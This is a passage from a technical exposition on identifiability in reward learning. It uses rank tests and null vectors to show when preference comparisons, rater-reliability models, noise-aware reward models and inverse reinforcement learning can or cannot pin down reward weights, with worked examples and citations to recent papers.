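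| 1 | −2 | −2 | $b\,(w_1-2w_2-2w_3)$ |

Suppose for now that the analyst knows $b$. The derivative matrix is

$$D = b\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows for length and detail are identical, so the rank is 2, the deficiency is 1 and the null vector is $(0, 1, -1)$. As before, the data can determine only $w_1$ and $w_2+w_3$. With $b = 1$, the weights $(1, 0.8, 0.2)$, $(1, 0.2, 0.8)$ and even $(1, 5, -4)$ all predict that the system picks the first option 73%, 73%, 88% and 27% of the time.

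Two of these comparisons would have been enough to reach rank 2, because the row $(1,1,1)$ is the sum of the two rows above it and $(1,-2,-2)$ is the top row minus twice the second. The extra comparisons are still useful because they test the model. If the system picks the first option 73% of the time in each of the top two comparisons, the model predicts 88% in the third. No weights would fit a well-measured 60%, so either the reward would not be a weighted sum of these features or the choice rule would be wrong.

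### An unknown temperature

Analysts rarely know $b$. Treating it as a fourth parameter adds a row to the derivative matrix, whose entries are the reward differences $w \cdot x_c$:

$$\left(w_1,\;\; w_2+w_3,\;\; w_1+w_2+w_3,\;\; w_1-2w_2-2w_3\right).$$

This row is a combination of the other three, with multipliers $w_1/b$, $w_2/b$ and $w_3/b$. The rank is still 2, but there are now four parameters, so the deficiency is 2. In the order $b, w_1, w_2, w_3$, the null vectors are

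$$(0,\ 0,\ 1,\ -1) \quad\text{and}\quad (b,\ -w_1,\ -w_2,\ -w_3).$$

Moving along $(b, -w_1, -w_2, -w_3)$ scales the temperature factor up and every weight down by the same factor. The combinations that stay the same along both null vectors are $b\,w_1$ and $b\,(w_2+w_3)$. Unless $w_1$ is zero, we can also estimate the ratio of the second to the first, which is how many points of accuracy a one-point increase in both length and detail is worth.

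Adding a comparison between two answers that differ only in length, $(0,1,0)$, raises the rank to 3. If $b$ is known, all three weights can be estimated. If $b$ is unknown, the trade-off between length and detail disappears, but the trade-off between $b$ and the overall size of the weights remains, so the data determine only $b\,w_1$, $b\,w_2$ and $b\,w_3$. No further comparison of this kind can separate $b$ from the weights, because $b$ multiplies them in every log-odds.

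Li and Xu deal with this by fixing the noise scale, since multiplying it and the weights by the same number leaves the distribution of responses unchanged. This is harmless when the analyst studies one system, but it makes comparisons between two systems ambiguous. If every fitted weight of one model is twice that of another, the first may have stronger preferences or may choose with less noise.

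One null vector now depends on the parameters, so a numerical check at a single setting can again pass a combination that the data do not determine. For example, $b + w_1$ passes at $b = w_1 = 1$.

### Whether the features or the questions are at fault

To find out why $X$ has rank 2 instead of 3, the analyst has to consider a larger table with a row for every pair of options the system could face. If that table has rank 3, the redundancy in the example is extrinsic, and a comparison like $(0,1,0)$ will remove it. If it still has rank 2, the redundancy is intrinsic.

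A null vector $\alpha$ of the larger table satisfies $\alpha \cdot f(A) = \alpha \cdot f(B)$ for every pair, so $\alpha \cdot f$ has the same value for every option. This can happen even when no two features are alike. For example, if the features are the fractions of an answer devoted to facts, opinions and instructions, they always add up to 1, so $(1,1,1)$ is a null vector. Raising all three weights by the same amount raises every answer's reward equally and doesn't change any choice.

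The same is true of categorical features. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues modelled which tasks language models pick, using 15 features divided into 48 levels. If every question has exactly one level of each feature, the level indicators for each feature add up to 1, so comparisons can determine at most 48 − 15 = 33 independent combinations of the 48 coefficients. The fitting penalty, rather than the choices, then determines the remaining combinations.

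A feature can also cancel out. Most comparisons used to train language models are between two answers to the same prompt. Any feature of the prompt, such as its topic, then has a difference of zero in every row, so its weight cannot be estimated.

### Items that no comparison links

Some analysts give each item its own score instead of computing the score from features. This is the same model with one feature per item, so comparing item $i$ with item $j$ gives a row with 1 in place $i$, −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, imagine a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. With the fruits in that order, the rows are

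$$(1,-1,0,0) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,0,1,-1).$$

The rank is 2 and the null vectors are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. If the person chooses many times, the data determine the score differences between apples and oranges and between bananas and grapes. But adding 10 to the scores of both apples and oranges does not change any prediction, so the data cannot determine whether the person prefers apples to bananas. Adding one more kind of comparison, such as oranges against bananas, raises the rank to 3 and puts all four fruits on one scale. The null vector $(1,1,1,1)$ remains because adding the same number to every score does not change any prediction.

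The comparisons form a graph with a dot for each item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. If the $n$ items fall into $K$ separate clusters, the rank is $n - K$. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual remedies for the shift when $K = 1$, which are to require the scores to add up to zero or to set one item's score to zero. Neither remedy connects separate clusters. An analyst who makes the scores in each cluster add up to zero gets a complete ranking, but that choice, not the data, determines the order of items from different clusters.

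A connected graph still does not guarantee finite estimates. If an item has won every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so its estimate goes to infinity. The estimates are finite exactly when, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten one in the other, a result the survey credits to Ford (1957). The rank test cannot check this condition, because the condition depends on which item won each comparison.

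Shared features can make it possible to predict choices between options that no chain of comparisons links. Li and Xu give an example with four options, each with two features, whose values are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. People compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, so the comparison graph has two clusters. Up to sign, the feature differences are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which have rank 2. Both weights can therefore be estimated and used to predict a choice between options from different clusters. This prediction depends on each feature having the same weight everywhere and on nothing else affecting the reward.

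Language-model judges that rank search results face the problem of separate clusters. A judge compares documents found for the same query, so scores for different queries have no common scale. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had the judge also answer five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it answers the query directly. The questions are the same for every query, so a model of the answers can estimate how far to shift and stretch each query's scores. The stretch mattered as well as the shift, ranging from 0.86 to 2.72 across the middle 90% of queries. After this adjustment, which cannot change the order of documents within a query, the correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

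Giving each item both its own score and a reward for its features creates another redundancy. Suppose a ranking of language models has a score $u_i$ for each model plus a weight on the model's size. Raising the weight on size and lowering each model's score in proportion to its size leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Fang and colleagues write in their survey that the item scores absorb all features that stay constant across comparisons. With four connected items and one such feature, there are five parameters, but the rank is 3. Li and Xu require the scores to add up to zero and to have no linear relation to the feature. The feature then gets all the variation that a straight line can explain, so its weight describes the fitted scores and is not evidence that size itself makes the difference. A feature that varies between comparisons of the same items, such as which answer appears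 first, does not have this problem.

### Raters of unknown reliability

Data sets often pool choices from several people or several AI judges, and some of them are more consistent than others. A simple way to model this gives each rater $j$ a reliability $\gamma_j$ that multiplies the difference in reward:

$$\eta_{jc} = \gamma_j\,(w \cdot x_c).$$

The parameters now multiply each other, so the table of differences no longer gives the whole answer. Take two raters and two weights, and let both raters answer comparisons that isolate each feature. The summary is $\gamma_1w_1,\ \gamma_1w_2,\ \gamma_2w_1,\ \gamma_2w_2$, and with the rows in the order $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, w_1, w_2$ the derivative matrix is

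$$D = \begin{pmatrix} w_1 & w_2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & w_1 & w_2 \\ \gamma_1 & 0 & \gamma_2 & 0 \\ 0 & \gamma_1 & 0 & \gamma_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The derivative matrix has rank 3, and its null vector is $(\gamma_1, \gamma_2, -w_1, -w_2)$. For example, reliabilities of 1 and 2 with weights of 1 and 0.5 predict the same choices as reliabilities of 2 and 4 with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. The data can determine the ratio of the weights and the ratio of the reliabilities, but not the size of either set.

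With $m$ raters and $d$ weights, the first rater's answers determine $d$ products, and each of the other $m-1$ raters adds one number, their reliability relative to the first. The rank is therefore $m + d - 1$, one less than the number of parameters, however many raters there are. If the table of differences has rank $r$ instead of $d$, the rank is $m + r - 1$. For example, if two raters answered only the four comparisons in the length-and-detail example, the rank would be 3 for five parameters.

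This count is the generic rank, and the actual rank can be lower. If all the weights are zero, every choice is a coin toss and the data can't distinguish a reliable rater from an unreliable one. The rank also falls if the raters' comparisons have too few features in common. If one rater judges only pairs that differ in accuracy and another judges only pairs that differ in length, the data determine $\gamma_1w_1$ and $\gamma_2w_2$ but not the ratio of the weights, because a strong response to length could come from a large weight or a reliable rater.

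Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove the corresponding result for AI judges that compare other models. The log-odds that judge $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ are $\gamma_k(s_i - s_j)$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores and $\gamma_k$ is the judge's reliability. The only changes that preserve every prediction are shifting all the scores by the same amount and rescaling the scores and reliabilities in opposite directions. They rule out both by requiring the scores, and the logarithms of the reliabilities, to add up to zero. They also require positive reliabilities, because otherwise flipping the sign of every score and reliability would reverse the ranking without changing any prediction. In their simulations, a statistical model that ignored differences between judges gave confidence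 intervals that missed the true scores more often as the data grew. They caution that a high $\gamma_k$ shows how sharply a judge responds to the ranking that the statistical model has learned, which need not be correct.

Judges may also favour one candidate regardless of merit. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models judge $j$'s log-odds on item $i$ as $a_jq_i + b_j$, plus noise, where $q_i$ is the preference that the judges share and $b_j$ is the judge's leaning towards the candidate labelled A. This adds another trade-off, since raising every $q_i$ by 1 and lowering each $b_j$ by $a_j$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from data of this form how much of a general lean towards candidate A is bias.

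Reliability can also depend on what is known about the rater. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, write it as a known function $\psi_0$ of the rater's circumstances plus a weighted sum of other functions. They point out that $\psi_0$ must not be zero everywhere, or the model cannot distinguish reliability from reward. For example, if reliability is $1 + \gamma \times$ (years of experience), raters with no experience have a reliability of 1, and their choices set the scale of the reward. This works only if the adjustable part cannot reproduce the known part. With $1 + \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \times$ (years of experience), $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ can offset any rescaling of the reward, so the redundancy returns. (The paper also assumes that the two sets of parameters interact only weakly, which appears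 to exclude this case.) Even when the redundancy is removed, the scale is still arbitrary unless the analyst has some reason to think that raters with no experience have a reliability of 1.

Raters might differ in what they value as well as in how consistent they are. A model with two hidden groups, each with its own scores for $n$ items, has $2(n-1)$ free scores and one group share, or $2n-1$ parameters. Each pair of items gives one probability, for a total of $n(n-1)/2$. Four items give six probabilities for seven parameters, so the model must be redundant. Five items give ten probabilities for nine parameters. The survey by Fang and colleagues reports a proof that with five or more items, and every pair compared, the two-group model is identifiable up to swapping the group labels, except at special parameter values.

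Researchers have also run the rank test itself on AI judges. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) examines whether a reference rater's errors correlate with the errors that AI judges share. When the ratings are on an ordered scale such as 1 to 5, the Jacobian has two null directions. One is the common scale, which does not affect the correlation. The other changes the correlation, so the same observed data are consistent with a correlation of 0.30 or 0.80. Adding more reference raters does not help, because each adds their own unknown scale.

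### A learned noise level

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the amount of randomness is the same for every option. Some reward models drop this assumption and learn two numbers for each answer, an average reward $r$ and a noise level $s$. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The attraction is that the model can distinguish a mediocre answer from one that some people love and others hate.

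Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons cannot determine the answers' average rewards and noise levels. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, and neither does multiplying every reward and every noise level by the same positive number. For example, average rewards of 2 and 1 with noise levels of 1 give a 76% preference for the first answer, and so do average rewards of 4 and 2 with noise levels of 2. For $n$ answers there are $2n$ parameters, and because of these two changes the rank is at most $2n - 2$.

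The derivative matrix has an extra null vector when all the noise levels equal $s$. This vector raises each reward by a small multiple of $r_i^2$ and each noise level by the same multiple of $2s\,r_i$. To first order, preference comparisons therefore cannot distinguish constant noise from noise that rises with quality, however many answers are compared. An example with four answers shows that the redundancy is close but not exact.

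| Answer | Reward, constant noise | Noise | Reward, rising noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.71 | −1.28 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.48 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 1.73 | 0.89 |

In the right-hand version, people disagree twice as much about the best answer as about the worst. Yet the two versions' predictions for the six possible comparisons differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. This may partly explain why Fang, Han and colleagues found that a model trained on comparisons alone learned rewards and noise levels that were strongly correlated.

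Their repair is to collect a second kind of data. For each answer, a labeller indicates whether its quality is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it is above a higher one $\tau_2$. The probability of passing threshold $k$ is $\Phi((r-\tau_k)/s)$. If $z_k$ is the value at which the normal curve reaches that probability, there are two equations for two unknowns, and the solution is

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

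Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer passes them 93.3% and 30.9% of the time. Then $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = -0.5$, so the noise level is 1 and the average reward is 1.5. A single threshold would fix the shift but not the scale, because stretching all the rewards away from the threshold and increasing the noise to match would leave the pass rates unchanged. Using two thresholds works, unlike adding reference raters, because the thresholds' positions are known and are the same for every answer.

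The proof assumes that the threshold labels reflect the same underlying quality as the comparisons, with the same noise. In the experiments, another reward model or language-model judges scored each answer, and percentiles of those scores served as the thresholds. Each answer therefore got one fixed label at each threshold, which could not show disagreement among people. How well the learned noise measures human disagreement depends on how closely the scores follow human opinion.

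The reported gains in accuracy should be interpreted with similar care. On one data set, adding labels from a DeepSeek judge raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73.2% to 80.4%. On a second benchmark, accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.2%, still below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Shifting or rescaling rewards never changes which of two answers has the higher reward, so removing those ambiguities cannot by itself improve accuracy. The judge's labels also add information about quality, which probably explains much of the gain. A simulation with known values is better evidence for the repair, because the two-threshold model recovered both the rewards and the noise, while models trained only on preferences did not.

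Researchers also commonly use models with normal noise to study what language models themselves prefer. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked for a choice between every pair of 144 scenarios, ten times each, and fitted a mean and a noise level for each scenario. The fitted model has 288 parameters, but the 102,960 answers can determine at most 286 independent combinations of them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead sets the noise to 1 for all 500 of its items. Fixing one noise level is enough to set the scale, so making the other 499 equal to it is an assumption about the AI model, not just a choice of units. One of the paper's main measures, how far the predicted choices lie from 50–50 on average, depends only on the choice probabilities, so the shift and scale ambiguities don't affect it.

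Neither study has separate clusters if its comparisons connect all the items. Comparing every pair guarantees this. *Utility Engineering* (2025) starts from a random graph in which each outcome appears in the same number of comparisons, then adds pairs whose order is uncertain or that involve rarely compared outcomes. A large random graph of this kind is almost certain to be connected if each outcome has at least three comparisons, and adding pairs cannot disconnect it.

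### How applied work handles the ambiguity

Researchers who fit feature weights to preferences seldom report a rank. Theoretical papers tend to assume full rank. Liu and colleagues do so by requiring the smallest eigenvalue of an average of products of feature differences to be positive, and Feng and colleagues by assuming that their information matrix has an inverse. Practical methods are more often designed to prevent rank deficiency or to choose one solution by convention.

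In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) first remove redundant features, then set the length of the weight vector to 1, and finally narrow the set of acceptable weights by asking a person to compare pairs of hypothetical outcomes. Fixing the length resolves the scale ambiguity by removing one degree of freedom, which is consistent with the rank test.

The step that removes features uses a different idea of redundancy. Shi and Knox draw a graph of which features cause which, and drop a feature when the ones they keep already account for its causes. This does not guarantee separable weights, because two features with no causal connection can still rise and fall together in every comparison asked. A cause and its effect may also vary independently enough for the data to separate their weights, in which case dropping the effect discards a distinction that the person's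 choices could have revealed. Running the rank test on the remaining features would take little extra work.

Shi and Knox's method also treats each answer as free of noise, so an answer shows which side of a boundary the weights lie on, not the log-odds. In the example with four comparisons, the answers would show that $w_1$ and $w_2+w_3$ are positive and that $w_2+w_3$ is more than half of $w_1$. They would not limit movement along $(0,1,-1)$. But the method normally starts by assuming that no weight is negative, which confines $w_2$ to between zero and $w_2+w_3$. An analyst who sees a bounded range for $w_2$ should check whether the answers or the starting assumption produced it.

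Because the method uses invented outcomes, its questions can include a difference like $(0,1,0)$ even if no recorded pair contains one, which removes extrinsic redundancy. But if the features are tied together by definition, such a question describes an outcome that cannot occur. An answer would still separate the two weights, but no real choice could confirm or contradict the result.

When the rank falls short and no new comparisons are possible, Li and Xu's convention is to require that the weights have no component along any null vector, which leaves exactly one set of weights for each set of predictions. For true weights of $(1, 0.8, 0.2)$, this gives $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$. These weights predict the four original comparisons perfectly, but length and detail have equal weights only because of the added requirement. The new weights predict that a padded answer and an equally accurate compact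 one are equally likely to be chosen, whereas the true weights favour the padded answer.

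## Running the test on sequential behaviour

When an agent makes a single choice, its log-odds depend only on the features of the available options. When it acts over several steps, it also considers the consequences of each action. An observer therefore has to work out how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the value of what follows. If the reward is unrestricted, behaviour in one environment is not enough to separate the two. If the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of features, it often is enough, and a rank calculation shows whether it is in a given case.

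### Potential shaping

Suppose a help-desk assistant makes two choices. First it either works from memory (action a, which leads to state A) or opens the customer's file (action b, which leads to state B). In either state, it then gives a short or long reply, and the task ends. The temperature is 1 and there is no discounting. An unrestricted reward has six numbers: $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the first step, $r_{A1}$ and $r_{A2}$ for short and long replies in A, and $r_{B1}$ and $r_{B2}$ for the same replies in B.

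A soft-optimal agent values state A at $V_A = \log(e^{r_{A1}} + e^{r_{A2}})$, and B in the same way. This is somewhat more than the reward for the better reply, because it includes the agent's bonus for varying its actions. Three log-odds form an exhaustive summary:

$$r_a + V_A - r_b - V_B, \qquad r_{A1} - r_{A2}, \qquad r_{B1} - r_{B2}.$$

If the assistant gives a short reply with probability $p$ in A and $q$ in B, the derivative matrix is

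$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 \\ p & 1 & 0 \\ 1-p & -1 & 0 \\ -q & 0 & 1 \\ -(1-q) & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the rows in the order $r_a, r_b, r_{A1}, r_{A2}, r_{B1}, r_{B2}$. The rank is 3, so the deficiency is also 3. The null vectors are

$$(1,1,0,0,0,0), \quad (1,0,-1,-1,0,0), \quad (0,1,0,0,-1,-1).$$

The entries of $D$ depend on the rewards through $p$ and $q$, but these null vectors do not. Adding $(0,1,0,0,-1,-1)$ to the rewards increases the reward for opening the file and reduces the reward at the next step by the same amount, whichever reply the assistant gives. The two rewards below differ by five times this vector.

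| | Carry on | Open file | Short, closed | Long, closed | Short, open | Long, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −5 |

Under both Reward 1 and Reward 2, the assistant carries on from memory 55% of the time. It gives a short reply 73% of the time with the file closed and 88% with it open. Read literally, Reward 2 describes an assistant that strongly likes opening files and strongly dislikes using them. If the file system breaks and action b leads to state A instead, an assistant that knows this would carry on from memory 73% of the time under Reward 1 but 2% under Reward 2.

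The general form of this change is potential shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. The agent receives a credit for heading towards $s'$ and repays it with its next action. The long-run value of every action in state $s$ falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. Since the soft-optimal rule depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state, behaviour does not change.

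With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, an unrestricted reward has $nk$ numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent log-odds, and at least $n$ numbers remain free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that exactly $n$ do. For any observed soft-optimal policy $\pi$ and any values $v(s)$ that an analyst cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward fits both:

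$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a].$$

The policy gives no information about $v$, so there is one free number per state. One combination of these numbers adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless. The other combinations can change the behaviour the reward predicts when actions have different consequences.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had shown in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies of a perfectly rational agent in every environment. As Cao and colleagues point out, that result does not rule out other changes that preserve behaviour in one particular environment. For a soft-optimal agent there are none. Kang traces this stronger result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economic models of repeated choice. (A perfectly rational agent reveals much less, because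 its choices show which action is best but not by how much. A reward that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.)

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state, which supplies the $n$ missing numbers. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the analyst specifies the cost of replacement in advance. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it does not limit which choices the model can fit. But it does affect how we should interpret the result, because an analyst who assumes that long replies are worth zero in both states will choose Reward 1 over Reward 2, whether or not the assumption is true.

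### Weighted features and the Hessian

Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$. A change in the weights can go undetected only if it changes the reward by a potential shaping, and a few features usually cannot produce many shapings. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a theorem that makes this easy to check. The theorem covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and assumes that the analyst knows the environment's dynamics and the agent's temperature.

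The theorem uses *feature advantages*. Let $Q_j(s,a)$ be the total amount of feature $j$ that the agent can expect to collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as usual. Let $V_j(s)$ be the average of $Q_j(s,a)$ over the actions the agent might take in $s$. The feature advantage is the difference,

$$A_j(s,a) = Q_j(s,a) - V_j(s),$$

and it measures how much more of the feature the agent gets from this action than from its usual mix of actions. These advantages take the place of the feature differences in the Bradley-Terry model, because

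$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial w_j} = \frac{A_j(s,a)}{\tau}.$$

Raising $w_j$ also makes the agent adjust its later choices. Those choices were already optimal, so the adjustment has no first-order effect on the value of $a$ and does not appear in the formula.

The authors fit the weights by minimising a loss whose expected value is $\tau$ times the expected negative log-likelihood. Its Hessian is

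$$H(w) = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[A_t A_t^{\top}\right],$$

where $A_t$ lists the advantages of all the features for the action taken at step $t$. This is also $\tau$ times the Fisher information, so the Hessian and the derivative matrix have the same null vectors. The theorem is that **the null vectors of the Hessian are exactly the weight changes that leave behaviour unchanged, and they are the same at every weight vector.**

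The proof starts from the curvature in a direction $\alpha$:

$$\alpha^{\top} H(w)\,\alpha = \frac{1}{\tau} \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(\alpha \cdot A_t)^2\right].$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. If $\alpha$ is a null vector, then $\alpha \cdot A(s,a) = 0$ for every state and action the agent could reach. Now treat $\alpha \cdot f$ as a reward in its own right, and let $V_\alpha(s)$ be the total that the agent can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. A zero advantage means that

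$$\alpha \cdot f(s,a) = V_\alpha(s) - \mathbb{E}[V_\alpha(s') \mid s,a],$$

which is a potential shaping with $\Phi = -V_\alpha$. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged whatever the original reward was and however large the change. A calculation of curvature at one point has therefore found a direction in which the weights can move any distance, from any starting point, without affecting behaviour.

The converse also holds. If $w$ and $w + \alpha$ produce the same behaviour, comparing the logarithms of their choice probabilities shows that the two rewards differ by a shaping. Every advantage $\alpha \cdot A(s,a)$ is then zero, and so is the curvature. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, so the weights do not affect which states it can reach. Whether $\alpha$ is a null vector depends on the features and the dynamics but not on $w$.

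In the ecologists' models, full rank at one setting did not rule out a lower rank at special values, or a distant set of parameters that fits equally well. Here it rules out both, so one calculation at any convenient weights is enough. If two weight vectors predict the same behaviour, however far apart they are, their difference is a null vector, which the test would detect.

Setting the weights to zero is often most convenient. If every state offers the same number of actions, an agent with zero weights picks among them uniformly at random, and the tester can compute the feature advantages without solving a planning problem.

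An unknown temperature removes some of this simplicity because it brings back the scaling trade-off from the preference comparisons, and that trade-off has a different null vector at every setting. The theorem does not need a fixed number of steps, however. In the discounted, never-ending tasks that Cao and colleagues study, two weight vectors also produce the same behaviour only when their rewards differ by a shaping, and that condition again does not involve the weights.

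### Two environments

The help-desk assistant's reward now has two features. Feature 1 equals 1 for opening the file. Feature 2 also equals 1 for opening the file, but −1 for any reply given with the file open. When both weights are zero, the assistant chooses each action half the time.

When the file system works, opening the file earns 1 point of feature 1 in total. It earns 1 − 1 = 0 points of feature 2, the same as carrying on from memory. The advantages of opening the file are therefore 0.5 and 0, and those of carrying on are −0.5 and 0. Both replies earn the same in either state, so the second step adds nothing. At temperature 1,

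$$H_{\text{working}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The null vector is $(0,1)$. The weight on feature 2 could be anything, because this feature is a potential shaping in disguise.

When the file system is broken, and the assistant knows it, action b leads to state A. Nothing then takes back the point that feature 2 pays, so opening the file earns 1 point of each feature. The advantages are 0.5 and 0.5 for opening the file, −0.5 and −0.5 for carrying on, and

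$$H_{\text{broken}} = 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with null vector $(1,-1)$. This environment determines $w_1 + w_2$ but not how the sum is split.

Each environment's Hessian has rank 1, and more data from that environment would not raise it. But if the same weights apply in both environments, a change in the weights is undetectable only if it is a null vector of both Hessians. Their sum has determinant 0.0625, so it has rank 2 and the two Hessians share no null vector.

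The log-odds of trying to open the file are $w_1$ in the working environment and $w_1 + w_2$ in the broken one. If the assistant tries 73% of the time when the system works and 27% when it does not, then $w_1 = 1$ and $w_1 + w_2 = -1$, so $w_2 = -2$.

At other weights, the size of the curvature changes but the null vectors do not. At $w = (1,5)$, the non-zero entry of the first matrix is about 0.20 and the entries of the second are about 0.0025, and their sum still has rank 2. However, the assistant tries to open the file in the broken environment 99.8% of the time, so an analyst would need far more data to estimate the second weight well.

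### Checking the rank without the Hessian

If the dynamics are known, the tester can skip the advantages and look directly for shapings among the features. The tester writes one row for each action in each state and one column for each feature, then adds a column for each state showing how a potential of 1 there would change the reward. The following table shows the result for the working file system, with the signs of the potentials reversed, which does not affect the rank.

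| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Start | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Open file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Short reply, closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Long reply, closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Short reply, open | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long reply, open | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two feature columns have rank 2 and the three state columns have rank 3. Together, the five columns have rank 4, a deficiency of 1, because the column for feature 2 is the negative of the column for B.

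Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition. If $F$ holds the feature columns and $S$ the state columns, behaviour determines the reward exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}[F, S] = \operatorname{rank} F + \operatorname{rank} S.$$

If the features are also linearly independent, the behaviour determines every weight. This version allows for limits on the agent, such as a cap on the time it spends in dangerous places, by adding a column to $S$ for each limit. With limits, the condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

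The extra columns are needed because a limit on behaviour can hide the strength of a preference. In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a limit, it would pick the better action 88% of the time, but a rule caps that action at 75%, so the agent picks it exactly 75% of the time. It would do the same if the better action had a reward of 5 or 50. From these choices, we can infer only that the difference in reward is at least $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

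The condition was tested on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. An agent with a separate reward weight for each of the 20 edge cells passed. An agent with a weight for every cell failed, because adding the same amount to all 36 weights is a constant shift, and changing the weights of all the cells in a restricted area imitates the limit on that area. When the fitted rewards were used to predict behaviour without the limits, the error was about $10^{-7}$ with the 20 weights and 0.02 with the 36.

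### How much a second environment adds

An analyst who does not want to choose a list of features can leave the reward unrestricted and look for more varied behaviour. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward can determine that reward up to a constant, if the agents act in sufficiently different environments or have different discount factors. Their condition for "sufficiently different" was hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates it as a condition on the rank of a matrix.

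A change in the reward escapes notice only if it is a shaping in both environments. Let $T^1_a$ be the matrix of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state in environment 1, and $T^2_a$ the same for environment 2. For each action, form the block

$$\left(\, I - \gamma_1 T^1_a \;\;\; I - \gamma_2 T^2_a \,\right)$$

and stack the blocks for all the actions. The resulting matrix has $2n$ columns, one for each state's potential in each environment. Its rank can never reach $2n$, because adding a constant to every reward is a shaping everywhere. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2n - 1$. More generally, $2n$ minus the rank is the deficiency: the number of free directions that remain when the analyst has seen both agents.

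Rolland and colleagues first ran the test on randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. The reward has 90 numbers, and one agent's behaviour leaves 18 of them free. With two environments, the rank was 35 in all 100 trials, the highest possible, so only the constant remained undetermined. The rank condition also held on a grid of 100 cells, both when the two agents faced different amounts of random slipping and when they faced the same amount but had different discount factors.

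If only the discount factor differs, the condition becomes simpler. Stacking the differences between each action's transition matrix and that of one reference action must give a matrix of rank $n - 1$. This means that for any score attached to the states, except a constant one, the expected value at the next step must depend on what the agent does. The same condition decides whether a single agent's behaviour determines a reward that depends only on the state.

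A deadline can substitute for a second environment. At the last step, an agent's log-odds reflect only the rewards available in its current state, plus any final payoff. One step earlier, they also reflect how much the agent values each state it might move to. The change between the two steps therefore gives information about the values that a policy without a deadline leaves undetermined. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent can be enough if its reward does not change over time and the analyst knows the final payoff. The proof also requires that the agent can reach every state at a common time, and that a matrix of expected visits to each state, with one row for each possible sequence of actions, has rank $n$.

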